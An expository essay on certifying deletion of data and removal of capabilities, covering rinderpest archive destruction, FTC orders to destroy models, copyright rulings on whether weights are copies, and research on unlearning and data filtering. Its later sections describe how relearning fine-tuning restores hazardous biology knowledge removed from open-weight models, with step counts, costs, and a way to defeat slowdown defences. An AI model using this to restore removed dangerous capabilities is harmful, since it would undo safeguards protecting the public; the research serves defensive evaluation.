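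Pirbright ran one of these facilities and had a large archive of its own. Before destroying it, the institute's scientists sequenced the full genomes of 51 wild viruses and of examples of three types of vaccine strain (King, Rajko-Nenow and colleagues, 2020, *Full genome sequencing of archived wild type and vaccine rinderpest virus isolates*). Their stated aim was to let the institute destroy its stocks while keeping the ability to recover the viruses if needed. They were concerned that destroying the archive without sequencing it would lose useful information, and thought the sequences might also help trace the source of a future outbreak. Both international organisations approved the plan.

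In February 2018 the Pirbright Institute destroyed 286 vials of rinderpest virus from 24 isolates (separately collected samples of the virus). It destroyed the last stocks in the archive on 14 June 2019. An inventory has to specify whether it counts vials or isolates. The 2018 round included about 12 vials for each isolate, so someone with a list of only the 24 isolates might destroy one vial of each and think the work was finished. In its June 2019 statement, the institute reported over 2,500 destroyed samples so far, but its rinderpest web page gives a total of more than 3,000. The two figures may refer to different dates or ways of counting, and a certificate would need an itemised list to settle the matter.

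A certificate would also have to list the exceptions. On the web page, the institute describes a plan to sequence the archived viruses and then destroy all stocks of them, but in the 2019 statement it excepts "a minimal number of reference samples". Pirbright also remains one of seven facilities approved to hold rinderpest virus, and laboratories elsewhere can still send stocks to such facilities. A certificate could therefore cover the archive as it stood in June 2019, apart from the reference samples. It could not guarantee that Pirbright holds no rinderpest virus, and it would not cover what other laboratories hold.

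Within those limits, Pirbright met a copy target and deliberately kept both the information and the capability. This makes sense given the harm it most wanted to prevent. Michael Baron, one of the scientists, considered accidental escape from a laboratory the biggest risk, and a genetic sequence on a computer cannot infect cattle by accident. Destroying the vials also left less to steal. It protects less against someone with the skill and equipment to recreate the virus. How much it protects against them depends partly on how long rebuilding would take, which a capability certificate would have to cover.

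### An inventory for a trained model

A company that deletes the hospital documents but keeps the model is, like Pirbright, keeping something derived from what it destroyed. Pirbright announced what it was keeping, but a company may not know what it still has, because training can leave many files besides the documents and the finished model. The table lists the main groups of files for the hospital example.

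| Item | What to list | What a search may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source files | The 1,000 documents as the hospital sent them, with any printouts | Email attachments and the contractor's laptop |
| Processed datasets | Cleaned, divided and shuffled versions, and any index of patients' names | Text that software has already converted into token numbers, where a search for a name finds nothing |
| Checkpoints | Every version of the parameters saved after training on the documents began | Automatic saves for recovery after a crash |
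| Adapters | Separate files with the parameters added in fine-tuning | Full models that already include an adapter |
| Optimizer states | Running averages saved so that training can resume | States stored inside a checkpoint file |
| Backups | Tapes, snapshots and cloud copies of everything above | Copies that a provider makes automatically |
| Distilled models | Models trained to imitate the fine-tuned model, and the answers used to train them | Models that another team built from saved answers |
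| Copies downloaded by others | The version, the dates of release and any known recipients | Copies that someone has published again under another name |

The list should also include the finished model, whether or not it legally counts as a copy. A company that keeps the model can mark it as kept, so that nobody takes the certificate to mean that the model was destroyed.

A file's nearest equivalent to a drive's serial number is its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's entire contents. Identical files have the same hash, so the company can use it to find exact copies under other names. But if an engineer has rounded the parameters to make the model run on cheaper hardware, the new file has a different hash and the search will miss it. Liu and colleagues had the same problem with text, where an exact search missed near-duplicates. To find altered copies of a model, the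 company needs records of which files its staff made from which other files.

Adapters can make deletion easier. Fine-tuning with an adapter leaves the base model unchanged, so the company can destroy every copy of the adapter file and still have the base model. However, an engineer may have merged the adapter into the base model's parameters to make the system faster. The merged model is a separate item, and deleting the adapter does not affect it.

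Optimizer states are easy to overlook because nobody uses them to answer questions. Many training programs adjust each step using running averages of earlier gradients. Adam, a widely used method, keeps two averages for each parameter. With g for the current gradient and a common setting of 0.999, one of them is

v(new) = 0.999 · v(old) + 0.001 · g²

Each later update multiplies an old gradient's contribution by 0.999. After 186 updates, the length of Gulati and Wunder's fine-tuning, the first batch's contribution would still have about 83 per cent of its original weight. Nobody could read a patient's file from the optimizer's averages, but the file helped to produce them. If the company retrained from the base model but loaded the old optimizer state by mistake, the deleted records would influence the new run.

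Backups can undo a deletion. If a server fails and the company restores last week's snapshot, the deleted file returns with everything else. Companies often let backups expire on a fixed schedule because removing one file from them is hard. A company that issues its certificate before the last backup expires should list that backup with its expiry date and say how it will prevent staff from restoring the file until then.

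A developer trains a distilled model on another model's answers, possibly without using any hospital documents. Those answers may contain or reflect what the first model learned from the patient files. Whether the distilled model counts as a copy is even less clear than whether the first model does. The inventory should still list it and note which version produced the answers, because a reader who considers it a copy would otherwise not know it exists.

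The company cannot destroy copies that other people have downloaded. It can withdraw the published file, ask known recipients to delete their copies and collect signed statements from those who do. A download counter gives only a rough estimate of how many copies exist, since one person may download the file ten times and another may share a single download with a hundred colleagues. The company can still certify that it has destroyed its own copies, as long as it lists the public release as an exception, with the version and the dates when people could download it.

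## Orders to delete models, and whether a model is itself a copy

The inventory for the hospital example included the finished model, whether or not the law treats it as a copy of the documents. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has avoided that question by ordering companies to destroy models because of the data used to build them. Such an order applies even if the model no longer contains any of that data.

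### The Everalbum order

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had improperly used customers' photos to train face recognition software, according to *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC issued its final order on 7 May 2021.

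Weil (2021) explains in *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* that in earlier cases the FTC had let companies keep their algorithms even when they had to delete the underlying data. Weil quotes Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, who compared the new remedy of destroying the algorithms to making a company give up money it earned through deceptive marketing. In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2021) wanted the agency to "deprive wrongdoers of technologies they build" with unlawfully collected images of Americans' faces.

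The text of the order, in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, uses the term "Affected Work Product" for what had to go. It means any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information that Everalbum collected from the app's users. Biometric information includes ordinary photos of identifiable people. With D(m) for all the data used to develop a model m, and U for the users' biometric information, the model is on the list if

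D(m) ∩ U ≠ ∅

meaning that the two sets have at least one item in common. One user's photo among ten million others is enough.

Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had 90 days, until 5 August 2021, to delete its face embeddings (lists of numbers computed from pictures of faces) and the affected models. It could keep the embeddings of users who expressly consented to them. The clause on models has no such exception, so, read literally, it also required Everalbum to delete a model trained only on the photos of consenting users. The company could keep anything that another legal duty required it to keep, such as evidence for a lawsuit. It then had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, and provide a sworn statement that it had deleted the material within 30 days after that duty ended.

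This definition leaves little room for machine unlearning. Suppose Everalbum had adjusted a model until it behaved exactly like one never trained on the users' photos. The adjusted model would still have been developed in part using those photos, because it began as a model trained on them. Only a model retrained from a clean starting point would fall outside the definition, and the company would still have to destroy the old one.

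The order does not specify whether a model distilled from an affected model used the photos "in part". The word "algorithms" is also broad. If engineers chose their training settings by checking which worked best on the users' photos, a file of those settings is arguably an algorithm developed with the photos. A company under such an order should list ambiguous items like these and its reasons for keeping or destroying each.

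### What a sworn statement proves

For each deletion, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. In 2022 the FTC imposed the same requirement on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-management app for children and teenagers. The complaint alleged that the companies had collected personal information from children under 13 without properly notifying parents or obtaining their consent. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the order, which gave the companies 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using that information and to swear that they had done so. A federal court approved the order on 3 March 2022.

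Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the FTC did not allege that Kurbo had trained any algorithm on the children's data, and that nobody had identified any affected work product. The companies may therefore have sworn truthfully that they destroyed everything on their list when the list was empty. A useful statement should include the number of models destroyed, even if it is zero, and a description of how the company searched for them.

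Perjury requires a person to swear to something they do not believe, so an honest mistake is not perjury. The threat of prosecution gives the signatory a strong reason to ask questions before signing. But a chief executive could honestly sign after three team leaders confirm the deletion, and still be wrong because a fourth team has a checkpoint on its server. The oath establishes that a named person believed on a certain date that the deletion was complete, and how reliable that belief is depends on how well the company searched for copies.

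The public can read part of the record in the Everalbum case. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* describes how the group asked the FTC to publish the company's compliance report, which outsiders would otherwise have had to request under freedom of information law. Everalbum had by then renamed itself Paravision, and its chief executive signed the report on 5 May 2022. The report covers all three deletions in one sentence, confirming that Paravision had sent the FTC the required statements on time. It does not give the number of models, their names or versions, or the method of destruction, so it contains less detail than a certificate on NIST's pattern would for a single disk.

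The report attaches signed acknowledgements from staff who received a copy of the order. An outsider can therefore count those staff but can't tell how many models the company deleted. The FTC may know more, since it received the separate sworn statements. It can also demand records and interview staff, and the order runs for 20 years.

### What the orders leave in place

Paravision also said in the report that it was still developing face recognition technology and selling it to companies and governments, and that the technology ranked among the best in the world. It said it had trained this technology only on public datasets, images of employees who had consented in writing, and images bought from suppliers whose contracts required them to obtain consent. None of this breaches the order, which even allows the company to train on users' biometric information if it explains the purpose and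 obtains express consent.

If the sworn statements are correct, the order met a copy target by removing particular models, but it left the capability in place. The engineers who built the deleted models still knew which designs had worked and which mistakes to avoid. The order did not cover data from other sources, and the company could buy more. Deletion may have reduced Paravision's capability somewhat by delaying its work and costing it money, but nobody stated how much delay or expense the order was meant to impose. Chopra's aim of depriving wrongdoers of technology would require such a figure.

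In December 2023, the FTC extended the remedy to copies held by other companies. Its order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, required the chain to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to instruct third parties to do the same. This addresses one gap in an inventory, the copies held by third parties, although an instruction to delete is weaker evidence than a deletion.

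In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC orders that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. That order concerned a tool for generating customer reviews and did not require Rytr to destroy a model. The decision suggests that the current commission is more reluctant to restrict AI products, but it does not settle whether the FTC would order a company to delete a model trained on unlawfully collected data.

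### Bartz v. Anthropic

A large copyright settlement in California applies to the source files but not the models, following a distinction the court had drawn in the case. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for downloading pirated books from two online collections, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). In 2025, the court held that training language models on books was fair use, which US copyright law permits, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not, as Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) recounts.

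Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy files. According to the Association of American Publishers' *AAP Welcomes Court's Final Settlement Approval in Bartz v. Anthropic*, these are all the original files of works that Anthropic torrented and downloaded from the two sites, along with "any copies that originate from the torrented copies". This would include a pirated book that an engineer had converted to plain text and renamed. *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors' Class Action Lawsuit* mentions an exception for scanned copies, presumably scans Anthropic made of printed books it had bought. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* reports that Anthropic must destroy the files within 30 days of final judgment and certify in writing that it has done so.

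Descriptions of the inventory differ in scope. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) refers more briefly to the destruction of "Class Members' pirated Works". The class covers only the owners of 482,460 listed works, which had to meet conditions such as timely copyright registration. An unregistered book from LibGen would be in the publishers' version of the inventory but not in the court's. A certificate should therefore repeat the settlement agreement's wording rather than summarize it.

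One class member asked the court to require the deletion of AI models as well. The court overruled this objection and similar requests because they went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. It also quoted Anthropic's representation that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi datasets was in the training corpus of any of its commercially released language models. This is a party's statement, not a court finding after an audit, and it does not cover models that Anthropic used only internally. Because it concerns only two datasets, it also leaves open whether the same books reached a model from another source.

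The court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. If the 30 days for destroying the files ran from that date, they ended on 19 August. *Status Report* (2026), filed on 2 September by Class Counsel, the authors' lawyers, states that no class member filed a timely appeal. Two groups of lawyers had appealed over fees, which does not delay the settlement, and Class Counsel expected the first payments by 15 November. The report concerns payments and does not mention the files. The court has kept jurisdiction to enforce the settlement, so the authors could go back to court if the certification never came or proved false.

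If the FTC's definition had applied, the list would have included any internal model trained partly on the pirated files. Under the settlement, the list could include such a model only if the model were itself a copy that "originates from" those files. The court ruled out that reading in this case when it answered the objectors, but courts in Germany and England have had to decide what a model contains.

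### How much of a book a model can hold

The legal argument depends on a technical fact that differs from one model and one text to another. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured it for models whose parameters anyone can download. They divided books into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave a model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

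p = p₁ · p₂ · … · p₅₀

To reach p = 0.5, the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 98.6 per cent on average. At 50 per cent per token, which is already confident for ordinary prose, it would produce the whole passage about once in a million billion attempts. A high p is therefore very hard to explain by luck or general skill at English.

Passages that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce with a probability of at least one half covered about 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book. For most books that Cooper and colleagues tested, the models had memorized little or nothing. They memorized much more of popular books than of obscure ones, probably because the training data contains many copies of popular books and quotations from them. It is therefore equally misleading to say in general that models store their training data or that they do not.

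The threshold of one half is a choice, because a user can try more than once. In n attempts, the chance of at least one exact recitation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of producing a passage on each attempt, it has about a 63 per cent chance of producing it at least once in 100 attempts. Whether the model "contains" the passage then depends on how many attempts count, much as whether a wiped disk still contains a file depends on who is trying to read it.

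### Two courts on whether weights are copies

The Munich Regional Court ruled on 11 November 2025 in a case that GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had brought against OpenAI. The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular training texts and only reflect what they have learned from the whole training set. The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the models' parameters, and that this was a reproduction under copyright law even though the text existed only as numerical values spread across the model. It reasoned that the text could be made perceptible again with technical means. The court also held that the German exception for text and data mining did not apply, because it covers copies made to prepare data for analysis but not copies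 that remain in the finished model.

A week earlier, on 4 November, the English High Court had decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, which licenses photographs, had dropped its claim about the training itself during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It still claimed that Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making its image generator, Stable Diffusion, available for download there. Getty argued that the model could be an infringing copy without containing any photographs, provided that making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, such as a file. But she held that it still had to be a copy, and that a model that has never stored or reproduced the works is not one, even if they influenced its parameters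 during training.

These rulings conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA could show the court nine texts that the model had reproduced, while Getty's argument did not depend on showing that the model could reproduce any photograph. The courts also applied different provisions to different kinds of model. Someone could accept both rulings and conclude that a model is a copy of the works it can reproduce, but not of the others that influenced it. It is less clear how an English court would treat a model that can reproduce half a novel. The Munich judgment was open to appeal, and in December 2025 the English judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

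Those who regard weights as copies compare them to a compressed music file. An MP3 does not look like a song and discards part of the original recording, but it still counts as a copy because a standard program can turn it back into sound. On this view, a model together with a short prompt is another such format.

One weakness of the comparison is that an MP3 player needs no help from the listener. Cooper and colleagues gave the model 50 tokens of the book to obtain the next 50, so the user already had to have half of each passage. A program that repeats whatever the user types can "reproduce" any book without containing any of them. The objection is much weaker when a song title is enough to produce the lyrics, because the user has supplied almost nothing. A court or an issuer can account for this by comparing the length of the prompt with the length of the output.

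Another objection is that nobody can point to the parameters that hold a given song. This makes the song harder to remove, but it matters less for whether a copy exists. If a company encrypts 1,000 patient files together, nobody can point to the part of the result that holds one patient's file, but anyone with the key can still read that file.

### Whether unlearning can meet a copy target

For the man who wants his hospital file deleted, the company's task depends on which rule applies to the model.

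If a model is never a copy, the inventory lists only the files. Once the company has destroyed those, it has met the copy target, even if the model can still reproduce the man's file. The certificate then doesn't involve unlearning. Reproducing the file may still be unlawful for other reasons, and data protection law has its own test for whether a model is anonymous, but a copy certificate would not cover that reproduction.

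If a model is a copy of whatever it can reproduce, the company must first test whether it can reproduce this file. If it cannot, the model is not on the inventory. Otherwise, the company may destroy the model or use unlearning to make the file unreadable in the parameters, much as a technician erases a disk without melting it. Unlearning can meet a copy target only under this rule. The certificate then needs to specify how much effort to recover the file the erasure should withstand, as it would for a disk. For example, the company might promise that 1,000 attempts at each passage of the file have at most a 1 per cent chance of producing it. The chance of success on a single attempt, p, must then be no more than about one in 100,000 for the prompts tested.

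Under the FTC's rule, the company must destroy the model because the model was trained on the file, regardless of what a test shows it can reproduce. Unlearning does not help, for the same reason it would not have helped Everalbum. The company may keep the base model, which it had before it received the documents, and fine-tune it again without the man's file.

The last two rules can also give opposite answers about the same model. Most models reproduce very little of their training data, so a model trained on the man's file may be unable to reproduce a word of it. The FTC's rule would put that model on the list, but the Munich court's reasoning would not. The reverse happens when a model can reproduce a listed file it was never trained on, as Liu and colleagues found when near-duplicates remained in the training data. Retraining satisfies the FTC's rule in that case, but the new model may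 still hold a copy of the text.

The choice of rule also determines whether downloaded models belong on the inventory. They do only if the parameters hold a copy of the file, because then everyone who downloaded the model has a copy too, and the company cannot erase those copies by unlearning its own version. A company that operates in both Germany and England may have to apply both rules, so a copy certificate for a model should name the rule the issuer applied, for example: "This inventory treats a model as a copy of any listed passage that it reproduces word for word in the tests described below."

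## Certifying that someone can no longer do something

The official wants to know what a person could still do with the model, which none of these rules about copies covers. Suppose the company writes back that "nobody can use our model to produce a working protocol". That may be true of a first-year student but false of an experienced virologist, who already knows how. No test can settle whether the claim is true, because it doesn't specify who is using the model.

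Even when the company has filled in every term of the capability target, cost(A, R, T) ≥ t, the cost is that of the cheapest method open to the actor:

cost(A, R, T) = min cost(m), over every method m that A could carry out with R

It is hard to prove that someone has lost a capability. If a tester's best method takes 40 hours, that is an upper limit on the time needed, and someone more skilful may need only four. To support a claim of lost capability, testers have to try many methods and fail with all of them.

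### Breakout time in the 2015 Iran deal

Diplomats have negotiated over a capability target of this form. In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme. The White House described the aim as lengthening Iran's "breakout time" from two or three months to at least a year. Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it decided to. Roughly,

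breakout time = enrichment work still to do / enrichment work per month

Under the deal, Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104, and its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300. To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose a bomb requires 120 units of work, the existing stock represents 60 of them, and the machines do 20 a month. The country is then three months from a bomb. Giving up the stock makes it six months, and also giving up half the machines makes it twelve, even though the country's engineers know as much as before.

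Every term in this promise had a definite meaning. The actor was the Iranian government, the resources were its declared centrifuges and uranium, and the task was to produce enough material for one bomb, not a finished weapon. American officials wanted a year because it would give other countries time to notice and respond. Inspectors could count the machines and weigh the uranium, and analysts used those figures to calculate how long the task would take. A secret plant would have made the calculation wrong, so inspectors also monitored uranium mines and centrifuge production.

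The promise lasted only as long as the limits were in place. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later installed more centrifuges and enriched more uranium. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran could now do in about 12 days the work that would have taken it about 12 months in 2018.

A company that has published a model's parameters is in a weaker position than the inspectors were, because nobody can see when a stranger starts training a downloaded copy. Making the lost capability harder to restore still reduces the number of people who will manage it, but it doesn't give anyone a chance to stop them.

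### Skills that documents do not hold

Iran kept its engineers throughout. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi considered what would happen if a country lost them. They interviewed nuclear weapon designers at American laboratories and argued that much of what designers know is tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that people learn through practice and from colleagues and cannot fully write down. If all design work stopped and no younger designers learned from the older ones, much of the ability would be lost even though the documents survived, and a later team would have to reinvent part of it.

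The Soviet Union's first bomb partly supports this view. Soviet scientists had detailed espionage reports on the American design, yet they needed four years from 1945, longer than the Americans had taken. A uranium shortage also delayed them, so missing skill explains only part of the difference. A future team would know that such a weapon works and would have far better computers. Lost tacit knowledge makes rebuilding slower, but probably not impossible.

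People can therefore lose a capability even if every copy of the relevant documents survives, and destroying the documents may do little if the skilled people remain. For instance, Pirbright kept the genome sequences when it destroyed its rinderpest stocks, but they would be of little use to someone who had never worked with viruses.

Unlike a retired designer's skills, a language model's abilities do not fade through disuse. A parameter file gives the same answers after ten years as on the day the company saved it. The model may also have learned some practical know-how from people who discussed failed experiments online. But it can pass on only what fits into words or pictures, and a student with a correct protocol may still ruin every culture she tries to grow. The official should therefore check whether the company's certificate covers writing a protocol or carrying one out.

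### Relearning cost

The closest equivalent of breakout time for a trained model is its relearning cost, the amount of further training needed to restore a capability the model was meant to have lost. Testers train the unlearned model on relevant material and record how many examples, tokens or training steps it needs to reach a chosen score. The relearning cost is C(θ, D, s), where θ is the model, D is the training material and s is the score.

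The number means little without a comparison, since a good model learns most subjects quickly. What matters is whether the unlearned model relearns faster than a similar model that never had the knowledge. A simple measure is the ratio

r = C(unlearned model, D, s) / C(model that never had the knowledge, D, s)

If r is close to 1, the attacker has to teach the model the subject almost from scratch. If r is close to 0, most of the knowledge was probably still in the parameters and unlearning only made it harder to reach.

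Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured both amounts of training. They trained small models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. One model was trained on all the articles and then put through RMU, a widely used unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal signals when it processes the unwanted material. Other models were trained without the articles that a classifier had marked as biology. They then trained each model on biology text until it predicted such text as well as an ordinary model did. The RMU model needed 13 million tokens, a model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental articles as well needed 92 million. Compared with that last model, r is 13/92, or about 0.14.

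Even r = 1 means only that relearning a capability costs as much as learning it, and a person with good textbooks and rented computers may be able to afford that. The official therefore needs to know the absolute cost as well as the ratio.

### WMDP and its limits

Most relearning tests on hazardous knowledge use the WMDP questions, which Li and colleagues released in 2024. The set has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and 1,273 of them are on biology. Subject experts wrote the questions about knowledge that is related to dangerous work but fairly harmless in itself, so researchers can publish results without publishing instructions for making weapons.

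A model that guesses blindly scores 25 per cent. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)/4

so that k = (4s − 1)/3. A score of 60 per cent then corresponds to knowing about 47 per cent of the answers.

However, models do not always guess blindly. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that anyone who picks the longest answer to each biology question scores 46 per cent. The formula would count that person as knowing 28 per cent of the material. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version that hides the options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately.

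Such shortcuts can distort results. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false biology documents, expecting the models to learn less real biology, but test scores often rose. The false facts could not have taught the models true ones, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language and therefore better at exploiting patterns in the test.

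The larger problem is that WMDP tests facts, while the official asked about a task. O'Brien and colleagues note that real biological risk may depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images and using software tools. A fall from 65 to 26 per cent doesn't measure how many weeks a student would need to write a usable protocol. To measure that, someone would have to give students a harmless task of similar difficulty, let half of them use the model, and compare how long the two groups took.

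### Withholding knowledge during training

A developer can try to prevent a model from ever learning hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They compiled a list of terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Their stricter filter removed every training document that contained at least two of those terms, about 8 per cent of the training documents. A less strict filter passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

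The filtered models scored at about chance on the version of WMDP's biology questions that doesn't show the answer options, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of general ability. When they then trained the models on the hazardous biology documents, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models remained substantially resistant for more than ten times as long as models with the best protections added after training. They also trained the models on harmless text from Wikipedia. Circuit breaking, an after-training protection that scrambles a model's internal signals on harmful text, soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

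O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 relearning steps is not very many. Anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run several thousand more. Each of their relearning runs took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about 136 dollars at an assumed four dollars per processor-hour. Good training material is harder to get. They cite a cost of over 200,000 dollars for building the WMDP questions and documents, and a truly dangerous collection might demand rarer expertise. Restoring the same model's lost capability could therefore take one actor a weekend and another many months, depending on whether R includes a ready-made collection.

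Filters also miss some hazardous sentences because they appear in ordinary documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that the language model GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages. They therefore tested filtering individual tokens as well as whole documents, using medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30, and the gap grew with model size.

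The 7,000-fold figure measures how little medicine the model absorbed from filtered text, not how much training it would need to relearn the subject. An attacker would train it directly on medical text, which is much faster. Against this kind of attack, Rathi and Radford report that filtering was ten times more robust than a leading unlearning method, similar to the advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found.

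Another approach, knowledge localization, trains the model on the material but confines what it learns to parameters that the developer can delete. Shilov and colleagues reserve a small share of the parameters for the unwanted subject, in this case biology. Texts labelled as biology update only the reserved parameters. During training on texts labelled as harmless, the computer switches those parameters off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled texts may update all the parameters. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

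This helps with labelling mistakes. In experiments with even smaller models, trained on English and Spanish stories, the unwanted subject was Spanish. Spanish texts that nobody had labelled still mostly changed the reserved parameters, so deleting those parameters removed much of what the model had learned from the texts. In the Wikipedia experiment, the localized model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, the same as the most strictly filtered model. It needed about 6 per cent more computation for the same general performance.

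Localization clearly separates the capability target from the copy target. The localized model was trained on every biology article, so the developer could not certify that the training run had excluded them. Under the FTC's definition in the Everalbum order, the model would count as one developed in part using that data. Yet measured by how much training it needed to relearn biology, it had lost as much of that capability as a model never trained on the articles.

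All these experiments concern factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that filtering toxic text has not given similar protection against toxic behaviour. They suspect this is because explaining a virus requires precise facts found in only a few documents, while being abusive does not. Success in filtering biology text therefore does not justify certifying that a model can no longer produce, for example, harassment.

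### How quickly unlearned models recover

Most companies asked to remove something from a model have already trained it and cannot afford to start again. The evidence on unlearning in this situation is discouraging. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, along with the filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues. They trained each model until it scored over 60 per cent on WMDP's biology questions. They repeated this at several learning rates, or step sizes, because a model can appear to resist training when the steps are too small.

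The table gives the average number of steps for some of these models. "Not reached" means the runs ended at 510 steps with an average score below 60 per cent.

| Model | Lowest rate | Second-highest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama, no unlearning | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| Unlearned with ELM | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| Unlearned with RMU | Not reached | 30 | 23 |
| Unlearned with TAR | Not reached | 66 | 66 |
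| Filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues | Not tested | Not reached | 126 |

A tester who tried only the lowest rate would have reported that RMU and TAR withstood relearning. At the highest rate, all nine unlearned models passed 60 per cent within 20 to 66 steps on average. Some needed barely more steps than the ordinary Llama, which had not undergone unlearning and started at 48 per cent.

The filtered model lasted longest, but it also failed after about 126 steps. This does not contradict the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues report. The effect of a step depends on the learning rate, the material and how much of it the computer processes at once, and the two teams also measured success differently. The comparison with the Llama models is also imperfect, because the filtered model comes from a smaller and less capable family and might learn any subject more slowly.

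Rosati and colleagues also built a defence that changes the model's parameters so that its answers stay the same but further training breaks it. At strong settings, every attempt at relearning broke the model, at every learning rate they tried. The defence also blocks harmless training, because it applies to all subjects alike. They then proved that, for a broad class of defences that work by slowing training down, an attacker who understands the defence can restore the speed by enlarging the model, with the extra computation rising only in proportion to the added size. A certificate based on such a defence would have to be limited to attackers without that expertise.

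Step counts measure how fast a capability returns. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much returns after a set amount of further training. It uses TOFU, a collection of biographies of invented people. No model can have learned about these people elsewhere, so a model trained without the chosen biographies never had the knowledge. Its score, extraction strength, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model needs less of a text to complete the rest exactly.

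For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, RMU lowered the score to 0.054, slightly below the 0.064 of the model never trained on the biographies. Chen and colleagues then trained both models on a mixture of forgotten and retained biographies. The RMU model's score rose to 0.755, while the other's rose only to 0.082. A tester who saw only the first scores might have wrongly concluded that the unlearning was complete. Retained biographies alone were enough to raise the score of a smaller RMU model, with 1 billion parameters, from 0.105 to 0.412, while the corresponding reference model stayed at about 0.06. Since that training included none of the forgotten text, most of what returned must have remained in the parameters after unlearning.

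Chen and colleagues had more success with a method that sets to zero some parameters that matter much more for the forgotten text than for the retained text. In the smaller model, the score after training on both kinds of text was 0.104, not far from the reference model's 0.071. But general performance afterwards was 0.46, against 0.60 for the reference. On WMDP's cyber questions, the method lowered a larger model's score from 58 to 43 per cent, and further harmless training did not raise it again. The method also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, from 79 to 67 per cent.

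A low relearning score can also come from a model that no longer works. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied 12 unlearning methods to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and gave 11 of the results the same amount of relearning. They recorded the gain in accuracy on WMDP's biology and cyber questions:

gain = accuracy after relearning − accuracy after unlearning

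Five of the models had clearly changed but still handled ordinary text. They gained between 6 and 30 percentage points, with RMU at 27. Three others gained about one point at most because the unlearning had wrecked them, although their results looked the most durable. They had fallen to chance on the hazardous questions and lost more than half of their accuracy on related harmless subjects, and they predicted ordinary text hundreds of times worse than before. The last three gained almost nothing because the unlearning had barely changed them, so they had nothing to recover.

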